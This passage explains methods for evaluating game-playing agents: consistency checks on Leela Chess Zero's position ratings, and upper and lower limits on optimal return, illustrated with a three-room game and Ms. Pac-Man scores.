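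Gross and colleagues also point out that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour, since an agent could do equally badly in both versions of every situation.

### Checking that evaluations agree

Some pairs of situations are equally hard, which gives an evaluator a way to check a program's judgement as well as its play. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with Leela Chess Zero. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers searched for pairs of positions that should have the same rating but didn't, using four kinds of pair:

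- With no pawns on the board and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.
- Swapping the two sides' positions and whose turn it is doesn't change the prospects of the player to move.
- When a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the expected result.
- Making the best move shouldn't change the expected result either, so Leela's rating should stay about the same after the move it recommends.

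The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than 0.1 and by more than 0.5 when Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation.

| Check | Positions tested | Differed by more than 0.1 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

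Leela was usually consistent, but the large differences are serious errors for a program that plays much better than any human. The 0.09% for rotated and reflected boards comes to about 180 positions. In one example, rotating or reflecting the board shifted Leela's estimate of a player's chance of winning by 69 percentage points. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers generated the boards for the first check at random and recorded the largest difference among several rotations and reflections, while they took the other positions from a database of real games.

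Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of Leela's inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many inconsistencies as random sampling, so the rates in the table don't show how easily someone could find a bad case on purpose.

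If Leela rates two equivalent positions differently, at least one rating is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Leela might still choose the best move in both positions. Comparing its ratings before and after a move it recommends can provide more direct evidence of bad play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

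To test play instead of ratings, an evaluator can have the agent play on from both positions. Each position is a relaxation of the other, so optimal play would get the same result from both. If the agent reliably does worse from one, it is making a mistake there. The opponent has to play both versions the same way, or the difference might come from the opponent.

A program can pass every consistency check and still be useless. One that rated every chess position as a draw would never contradict itself.

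### Limits on the optimal return

The tests so far can show that a policy isn't optimal, but not that it is. To show that a policy is optimal, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the return any policy could earn. The best possible return in an easier version of the game is one such limit. Any policy's return is a lower limit on the optimal return, so if the tested policy's return equals the upper limit, the policy is optimal.

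The three-room game shows how these limits narrow down the optimality gap. In the table, an evaluator tests the coin-taking policy, which returns 4 from the Gate, without knowing that the optimal return is 8.1.

| What the evaluator learns | Optimal return is at least | Optimal return is at most | Gap of the coin-taking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy returns 4 | 4 | unknown | 0 or more |
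| In an easier game, where the Gate leads straight to the Vault, the best return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Another policy walks to the chest and returns 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 | 4.1 to 5 |
| Nobody can open the chest before the third action, so it is worth at most 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

After the second row, the coin-taking policy might still be optimal. Its return of 4 is well below the upper limit of 9, but that gap doesn't prove that a better policy exists. The third row shows that the coin-taking policy isn't optimal by providing a policy with a higher return. At that point, the evaluator knows that the policy that walks to the chest is at most 0.9 short of optimal, but can't tell whether it is optimal until the last row, where the two limits meet.

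Steinmetz and colleagues proved more generally that an upper limit on the optimal return never helps to confirm that a policy is making a mistake. The evaluator always needs evidence that a better return is possible. Calculating separate limits for two situations and comparing them doesn't remove this need. The relaxation test avoids the problem because it also uses the fact that one situation is no harder than the other.

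Some upper limits always stay above the optimal return. Suppose a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 10 points for a correct guess. Every policy averages 5 points. An evaluator might calculate an upper limit from an easier game in which the player sees the coin first and can average 10. That limit is valid, but the 5-point gap has nothing to do with the quality of the policy. The same kind of gap appears in any game of chance when the evaluator calculates the best play with knowledge of future dice rolls or enemy movements.

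In a real game, the lower and upper limits on how far a policy is from optimal may be far apart. On the single Ms. Pac-Man level that Szita and Lőrincz used, a player could earn at most 13,900 points, excluding fruit. Their hand-written policy averaged 7,547 points and their best learned policies averaged 8,186. The hand-written policy was therefore between 639 and about 6,353 points below optimal. The learned policies were at most about 5,714 points below optimal, and they might have been much closer, because even a perfect player may not be able to catch every ghost every time.

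One of their games reached 13,900 points, but this doesn't raise the lower limit to 13,900, because the optimality gap compares expected returns and a single game can go unusually well by luck. To raise the lower limit, someone would need to find a policy with a higher average score. To lower the upper limit, they would need to prove that the ghosts can sometimes escape even a perfect player.
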